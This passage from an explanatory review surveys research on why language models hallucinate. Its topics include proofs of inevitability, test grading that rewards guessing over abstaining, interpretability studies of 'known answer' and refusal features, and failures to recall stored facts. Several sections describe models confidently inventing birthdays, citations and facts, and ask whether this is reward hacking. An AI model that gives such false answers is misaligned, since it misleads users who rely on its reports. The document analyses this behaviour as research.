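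This model is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense, meaning that its output no longer resembles the training text. Every date it gives is correct, so it could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, where the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often they are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread as saying that a model must become worse at judging its own accuracy to stop making things up.

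A base model can also avoid errors by only reciting true documents from its training text, though few people would want to use it. *Innovation* (2026) looks for the simplest condition that implies hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework. It ties hallucination to how often a model goes beyond its training text, and concludes that more training data alone cannot eliminate the errors of a model that does.

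In a talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem therefore explains why a base model would invent a birthday, but it does not by itself explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented one after post-training.

### Proofs that no model can avoid hallucination

Another group of proofs appears to show that hallucination is unavoidable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The proof assumes that a program can list all the language models of some kind and every possible prompt. It defines the correct answer to the first prompt as one the first model does not give, the correct answer to the second as one that neither of the first two models gives, and so on. The hundredth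 model is then wrong about the hundredth prompt and every later one. Better training data cannot help, because the correct answers are defined to differ from whatever the models answer. The paper's most general theorem extends the conclusion to every computable language model.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers for which every model answers infinitely many prompts incorrectly. As the title indicates, these errors need not matter much in practice. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a million pages, and on all of those, would fail on infinitely many prompts without any user noticing.

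These proofs also define hallucination more broadly than as a confident falsehood. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every prompt, a program that always gave that reply would never fail, and the stronger theorem would be false. The construction must therefore count "I don't know" as a failure on infinitely many prompts. The proofs establish that no computable system can answer every possible question correctly, but not that a system must invent an answer when it could abstain. They also have no bearing on how often models get birthdays wrong, since a lookup table can hold any finite number of birthdays.

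### Why a guess never loses

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so even a guess with a 2% chance of success is worth 0.02 points. The best strategy is therefore never to abstain, just as a student should leave no blanks in an exam that does not penalise mistakes.

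A penalty changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between zero and one. The average score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average.

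| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 2% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.96 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.92 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.80 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Examiners have long used penalties for wrong answers. Until 2016 the American SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. Kalai and colleagues also propose that the penalty be stated in each question. Otherwise, a cautious model can score best under one scoring rule and a model that guesses more under another. The researchers want stated penalties in the main tests that developers already compete on, because they expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence when most other tests reward guessing.

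"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential tests in mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards, and two were widely used standalone tests. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

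The survey covers the headline scores on a few prominent leaderboards. One of them, HELM, belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests count "I don't know" as correct, but developers advertise the headline scores. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%, while making almost four times as many errors.

### Whether grading made the models guess

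Kalai and colleagues also tested how accuracy scores would affect a developer's choices. They had each of the four models from their scoring-rule experiment answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, but lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. With a one-point penalty for each error, however, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

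This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but not that developers rejected such fixes in the past. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise test scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but they did not test it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticises the analysis for naming both inability and incentive as causes without separating them experimentally. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply would differ between them.

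A post on the forum LessWrong, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate* (2026), asks why leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their test scores keep climbing. If developers cared only about scores, guessing should not have declined. The post covers only the paper's abstract and introduction, but the question is fair. The *Nature* version of the paper acknowledges that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. This trend fits a milder form of the grading argument, in which reducing guessing lowers accuracy scores but some developers do it anyway.

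The post's author also tried the birthday prompt on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they did not know. DeepSeek's default model made up a date three times in a row, but said it did not know once the prompt explicitly offered that option. A single prompt is weak evidence, especially one that a paper has made famous. Still, DeepSeek's model evidently could abstain, and its weights and its knowledge of the date were the same for both versions of the prompt.

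The same author suspects that grading mistakes matter as well as grading rules. Human graders and reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, cannot check everything, so a plausible falsehood may get a high score. Training could then encourage a model to give a false answer even when it has the information to do better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly notes that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers and that language models acting as judges favour long ones. Kalai and colleagues mention faulty judges too, but their calculation assumes that the grader catches every error.

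Grading mistakes would weaken the remedy. Suppose the penalty is 9 points but the grader marks half of all wrong answers as correct. An answer with probability q of being right then earns the point with probability q + (1 − q)/2. Guessing raises the expected score when that probability exceeds 90%, so q only has to exceed 80%.

The result that is hardest to explain by incentives alone comes from the *Nature* paper. The four models abstained more when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining, but they still answered too often. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale at 75% and 90% credit, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that followed the stated rule and estimated its chances accurately would average at least zero. Either the models did not follow the rule consistently,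 or they overestimated how likely they were to be right.

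## The view that models misjudge what they know

Some researchers treat overconfidence as a main cause of hallucination, because a model that overestimates its chances of being right will guess when it should abstain. In their view, a model has an internal signal of whether it can answer a question, and it makes something up when the signal wrongly indicates that it can. Gaps in knowledge would do little harm if the signal reflected them, but a model with a poor signal could still hallucinate even if it had stored far more facts.

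If this view is right, models carry information about what they know, and that information affects whether they answer. Researchers had evidence for the first claim years before they could test the second.

### Early tests of self-knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, a model answered a question and then estimated the probability that it was right. The answers it rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The estimates also improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question. This may help because widely varying answers are a sign of guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

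In another test, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before proposing an answer, whether it would answer a question correctly. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training. A model trained only on trivia could still partly distinguish the arithmetic and coding problems it could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities no longer matched how often it was right.

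A model might pass such tests by learning which questions are generally hard. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the estimates seem to contain some information specific to the model. This does not show that a model uses that information when it decides whether to answer.

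### Tracing a model's computation

A model's computation is hard to follow one neuron at a time, because researchers generally think each neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper. The study applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

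The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features raised or lowered each other's activity and the probability of the next token. They then removed the less important parts of the graph and grouped features with related meanings.

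The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers tested it by changing the activity of features in the original model. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph for this answer ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Using the same method, they found that features for rhyme words were active before Claude wrote the lines ending in those words.

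### The default to decline

Without chat formatting, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is obscure, so this was a guess. When a user asked in a chat what sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the apology to features they labelled "can't answer". Features active in any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate these, which suggests that Claude declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and Claude says "Basketball".

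The researchers also found a hallucination that fits this account. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" as a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The paper is famous in his field, but he did not write it. When a user asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, who worked on the study, Claude declined to name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson.

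| Person in the question | Change to Claude's features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | None | Declines |
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" raised | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | None | "Basketball" |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" lowered | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" raised | Does not decline |
| Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a paper he did not write |
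| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" lowered substantially | Eventually declines |

The last row shows that the false answer depended on the "known answer" features. It does not show that those features were too active, because lowering them also makes Claude hesitate about Jordan, where its answer is right. The evidence for misjudgement is that the features were active at all when Claude named the wrong paper.

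Unexpectedly, raising the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts, relative to their normal activity, to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents successful cases, so the Karpathy example cannot show how common this kind of hallucination is.

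The account could also apply to Kalai's birthday. His name appears on many research papers, so a model might recognise it without having learned his date of birth. If DeepSeek-V3 has a similar circuit, recognising the name could have switched off a tendency to decline to answer.

### Steering towards refusal or invention

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related signals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

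To find the signals, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into features. They gave each feature a score based on the activity at the last token of each name:

s = f_known − f_unknown

Here f_known is the share of known names on which the feature is active, and f_unknown is the same share for unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers scored each feature on four types of entity and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it could not be specific to one type, such as films or basketball players. They chose an unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The known-entity feature is active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men".

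Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers d that researchers can add to the model's activity x:

x_new = x + αd

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. Ferrando and colleagues set α so that the addition was about twice the size of the activity itself. Steering along the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

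Steering along the known-entity direction had a smaller effect. It made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence that the unknown-entity signal produces refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that the known-entity signal produces invented facts. Unlike in Gemma, raising the unfamiliar-name features in Claude was not enough to cause a refusal.

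The unknown-entity direction also affected recall. It made later parts of the model attend less to the name, and that attention carries facts about the entity to the answer. If a familiar name wrongly activated the direction, the model might therefore be less able to answer questions about that entity.

### A familiar name is not a known fact

A model's recognition of a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the two separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The test included 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Using a model's activity before it answered, a simple classifier separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly at every size.

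Accuracy depended much more on size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct. The count was 0 out of 42 for the smallest model, then 2, 10 and 19 as size increased. This grading was harsh, partly because it counted some truncated answers as failures, but a more lenient method still showed a rise from 6 to 33. The smallest model evidently recognised many athletes it could not reliably describe. A small follow-up to the Gemma work, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, likewise found that steering still works in Arabic when the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

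*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such errors are hard to detect. A model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears near that city's in its training text. If the model says that an obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have no such association to draw on.

To identify associated errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. They classed a false answer as associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. They then tested several methods of detecting false answers in Llama 3 8B. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. When trained to decline instead of making these errors,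 the model did so in 82% of the unassociated cases and 33% of the associated ones.

These results suggest that the internal signal mostly reflects whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's false answers, but they rose from 1% of all answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia to 14% for the most-viewed. People probably ask about famous subjects more often, so the 16% figure may understate the problem.

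Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of likely error on the questions the model answered. The best feature they found in an earlier 2-billion-weight Gemma chat model scored 0.73 on the same scale. This feature is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. The model therefore contained some signal of its mistakes, but a much less reliable one than its signal for recognizing names.

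How often models hallucinate also depends on the kind of fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 kinds of fact. The models made up answers more often when a single linear formula could closely approximate the model's representation of the answer from its representation of the subject. Such a formula works well for the country of a landmark and less well for the chief executive of a company. The correlation between how well the formula worked and how often a model made up answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the models.

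Lu and colleagues suggest that the formula supplies a plausible answer even for a subject that does not exist. Incentives could produce a similar pattern, because "United States" has a reasonable chance of being right about a landmark, while a made-up name for a chief executive has almost no chance of being right. The correlation remained after some controls for how concentrated the possible answers were, but the researchers could not fully separate the two explanations.

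### When a model has the information but answers anyway

Brzezinka's models had a good signal for invented names but hardly ever acted on it. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and did not mention declining, which may have discouraged the models from doing so. Still, a faulty name-recognition signal cannot explain these made-up answers.

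Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe hallucination of this kind as a failure of control. They gave ten models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definitive answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, they calculated

Δ = z_answer − z_abstain

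where z_answer is the model's highest score for any token that could begin an answer, and z_abstain is its highest score for any token that could begin an admission of ignorance. One model had a Δ of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one. The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time.

Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had information that distinguished the two. But Δ was still zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a small share of each model's components. The components that favoured answering tended to act earlier, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

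Strengthening the abstaining components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised mistaken abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read the components separately raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut mistaken abstentions to 13%. Some of this gain may come from the classifier learning what unanswerable questions look like in those tests, since the gain shrank to about 7 percentage points on two new ones. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as Kalai's birthday.

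Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the cause of hallucination in individual neurons. In six models, fewer than one neuron in a thousand could predict whether a trivia answer was false with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. If so, some hallucinations may come from pressure to give the user an answer, even when the model correctly judges what it knows.

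A replication weakens this evidence. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that such neurons predict false answers, but switching them off in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons instead lowered it to 48.2%, so the selected neurons may account for less than half of the drop. The grading counted refusals as wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the model made up fewer answers. Of the 22 neurons selected across three tests, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had passed over, so other neurons probably carry the signal too.

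### How training shapes the signal

The default to decline comes from training. Claude named a sport for Batkin when it was simply continuing text, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute its refusal to do so in chat to post-training. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions using the Gemma base model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to distinguish known names from unknown ones, and post-training then used that distinction.

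The misjudgement view is compatible here with the view that blames training, which offers a possible reason why the mechanism linking an unfamiliar name to a refusal was left weak. Grading that rewards guessing would give developers little reason to strengthen that link. The link is very weak in Brzezinka's models.

The two explanations differ more on what would fix the problem. If models abstain too rarely because of incentives, rewarding abstention should be enough to reduce false answers. But if the signal does not distinguish a familiar name from a known fact, the same reward will also make models withhold answers they could have got right. Reducing false answers without losing correct ones would then require a better signal, or better use of the information already available.

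### Whether misjudgement is a failure of rationality

People often call overconfidence irrational because a rational person's confidence should match the evidence. A model that misjudges what it knows is irrational in this broad sense, but calling it irrational adds little to calling it badly calibrated. Stable rationality is a narrower idea that requires a model's answers to agree with each other, with the evidence supplied and with its statements elsewhere. A model can meet that standard and still misjudge what it knows.

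Brzezinka's models come closest to being irrational in the narrow sense, since their internal activity distinguished invented athletes from famous ones but their answers mostly did not reflect the difference. However, a pattern that a classifier can detect in that activity is not a statement by the model. The models would contradict themselves only if they also said that they did not recognise the athletes they had just described.

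A model might instead say that it recognises entities it does not know. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various unknown entities, it leaned towards "yes". An invented fact about one of those entities would be consistent with that answer, so checking the two for contradictions would not catch the error.

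## Are the missing facts absent, or stored but not recalled?

When DeepSeek-V3 made up dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the right date may have been missing from its weights, which researchers call an encoding failure. Or the date may have been stored but not retrieved in response to the question, which they call a recall failure. A user sees a wrong date in both cases and can't tell them apart from that alone.

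If most false answers concern facts that a model never stored, lack of memory is a fair explanation for them, as the missing-abilities view holds. But if the facts are in the weights, the model has the memory and fails to use it, so improving recall would help more than adding storage.

### The older belief that rare facts are not stored

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions that had about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000. The count was rough, since only a third of the "relevant"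 documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too. The researchers estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that good accuracy on rare facts would take roughly a quadrillion weights.

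Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that larger models mainly memorise more of the popular facts. Size still limits storage, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly two bits of knowledge per weight.

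Both studies measured whether models answered correctly and inferred from this what the models had stored. A wrong answer alone does not show that a fact is absent, because the model might have stored it too weakly for a bare question to retrieve it.

### A test that separates storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built WikiProfile to test whether missing facts are absent from a model or stored but not recalled. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

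One fact tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To see whether a model has stored it, the researchers give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and have it continue the text. A second version follows the same passage with a question. To see whether the model can recall the fact without the passage, they ask who the bassist was and which band Paterson formed, each in two wordings. They also ask multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

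Each model answered every question eight times. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Partly correct answers and refusals do not count. A model has *encoded* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions that include the passage. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage. The researchers tested encoding only with thinking off, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowledge with thinking both off and on. Combining these results gives five profiles.

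| Profile (% of facts) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known directly | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

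Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. With thinking turned off, they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and with thinking on they still missed 11–12%. GPT-5.2 had encoded less, but recall failures still accounted for more than 70% of the facts it did not know. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the model with 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

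These failures were mostly false answers, since fewer than 5% of responses were partly correct or fell outside the right-or-wrong grading. The instructions told models to give only a concise answer, which did little to encourage them to abstain, so WikiProfile cannot show why they answered falsely instead of abstaining.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

A model must pass all four tests to count as knowing a fact, but only one of two to count as having encoded it. Suppose a model had a 92% chance of passing each test, with or without the passage, and that its results were independent. It would pass at least one of two tests for 99% of facts and all four for only 72%. Those figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's, yet this hypothetical model has no special trouble recalling facts without the passage.

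In practice, results on four questions about the same fact are not independent, so the scoring cannot account for the whole gap. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the questions with the passage. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for about 65%. By this narrower measure, it failed to recall about a sixth of its encoded facts rather than about a third, which is still more than the share of facts it had failed to encode.

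The passage of about 100 words may also contain clues to the answer, such as names and dates that a model could use to narrow the possibilities. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and nearly all facts still counted as encoded when they required 99% of answers to be correct, so occasional lucky guesses don't explain the result. But a strong clue would let a model answer correctly every time. Passages about events after a model's training ended would give a useful comparison, because a model that completed many of those correctly must be inferring the answers.

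The choice of facts matters more for how far the result applies. Calderon and colleagues took them from Wikipedia and deliberately looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure small models too. The 95–98% figure is therefore little evidence about other kinds of facts, such as the birthdays of computer scientists.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of WikiProfile facts from the least-visited pages with the fifth from the most-visited pages. The facts from the least-visited pages were harder to recall but only slightly less likely to be encoded.

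| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Of those encoded, known directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Of those encoded, known with or without thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

All the leading models showed this pattern. The smaller Gemma models did not, because they often had not encoded the rare facts. The older studies may therefore have been right about the models of their time, and recall may have become the larger problem as models grew.

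Other evidence suggests that models still fail to store some facts about less popular entities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) includes questions about entities such as museums, bridges and sports clubs. For entities with articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right about 30% of the time and the founding year about 26%. Recall of names improved much more with popularity than recall of years did, which suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own. Wrong answers reached 37–47% on questions about years but stayed below 1% on questions about capitals. The study did not separate encoding from recall, so some of the missing years may be stored in the weights but not recalled.

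By contrast, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 little-known facts for which sources give more than one answer. The three strongest models failed to produce any documented answer only 2–3% of the time. They had more ways to be right, and someone had documented each answer. Facts described as "rare" evidently vary widely in obscurity.

### Reversed questions

Models can also recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, then asked for the celebrity child of each parent it had named correctly. It got the parent right 79% of the time and the child 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to identify Tom Cruise as her son.

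The celebrity data do not show what the training text contained, so Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of these facts when given the description, but the right description for only 0.1% when given the name. In a matching experiment, the training sentences put the name first. When GPT-3 was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The same kind of model could easily reverse a statement placed in its context window.

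Calderon and colleagues think the problem with reversed questions is recall. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of encoded facts and both reversed questions for 74%. But in multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They conclude that models have the association in both directions but cannot always produce the answer.

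That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a multiple-choice question supplies the answer as an option. If the options for "Which band did Bobby Paterson form?" include Love and Money, a model can start from the band and recall its bassist, which is the original direction. A model that had stored the fact only in that direction could therefore answer correctly. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented facts is better evidence about what a model learns from text that states a fact in only one order. For facts that appear on the web in both orders, a recall failure is more plausible.

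On either explanation, a model can answer one question about a fact incorrectly even though its weights contain what it needs to answer another. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from its weights.

### How thinking brings out stored facts

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Gains were largest where recall without thinking was weakest. GPT-5, for example, improved by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

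Naming a bassist involves nothing to work out, so it is unclear why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues found evidence that thinking does more than make answers more varied, so that some happen to be right. Models trained to think became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only told to reason step by step, did behave as if their answers had become more varied. They were right at least once on more questions, but right nearly every time on fewer. Thinking might also help a model infer the answer from related facts. This is harder to rule out, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts from which it could infer it.

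Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the mechanism more directly by using models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. Thinking helped about as much on simple questions as on those labelled as needing several steps.

In one experiment, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a checked set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra length mattered and not just the switch to thinking mode, probably because each additional token gives the model more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. Filler never helped as much as real thinking.

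The content of the thinking helped too. With thinking turned off, the model wrongly answered that the tenth king of Nepal was Jitari Malla. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from that list, removed the statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. The model again answered correctly. When the facts were replaced with meaningless filler of the same length, it answered with the seventh king. Recalled facts helped more than filler across both question sets, so they seem to act as cues. The cues can also mislead. Even on the same question, the model answered correctly less often when its thinking contained a false fact.

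Reasoning models do not make full use of their stored knowledge by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that these models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning improved their recall further.

These results support a narrow version of the missing-abilities view, close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who classify hallucination under retrieval. Models give some false answers because they cannot recall facts stored in their weights, and extra computation often corrects these errors. The models improved without gaining the persistent memory that LeCun says they lack.

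### Rewording a failed question

Kim and colleagues also looked for reachable facts. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings but no added hints. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion", after experiments in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark although they know it was Noah. They called an error a confabulation if no version corrected it and the model never expressed doubt.

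| Instructions used | Right on some version | Never right, some doubt | Never right, no doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three asking only for an answer | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| The same, plus one inviting "I don't know" | 64% | 32% | 4% |

On these figures, most errors concerned facts that the models could sometimes produce. The second row matters more for the cause of hallucination. The invitation added no knowledge, yet it led the models to admit doubt on most of the questions they never got right, so a missing or unreachable fact had not forced them to make something up.

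However, the fall from 36% to 4% overstates how well the invitation works. A question moved into the middle column if the model expressed doubt about just one version, even if it confidently gave false answers to all the others. The figures also don't show how the invitation affected errors in the first column, because one right answer kept a question there whatever else the model said.

Lucky guesses may inflate the first column. For a typical recoverable question, Gemma answered about 17% of the wordings correctly (roughly five of 30) and Llama about 13% (roughly four). A model that doesn't know the answer but has a 5% chance of guessing it each time would be right at least once in 30 independent attempts 79% of the time. The chance on each attempt is higher for questions with few plausible answers, such as the month of an event.

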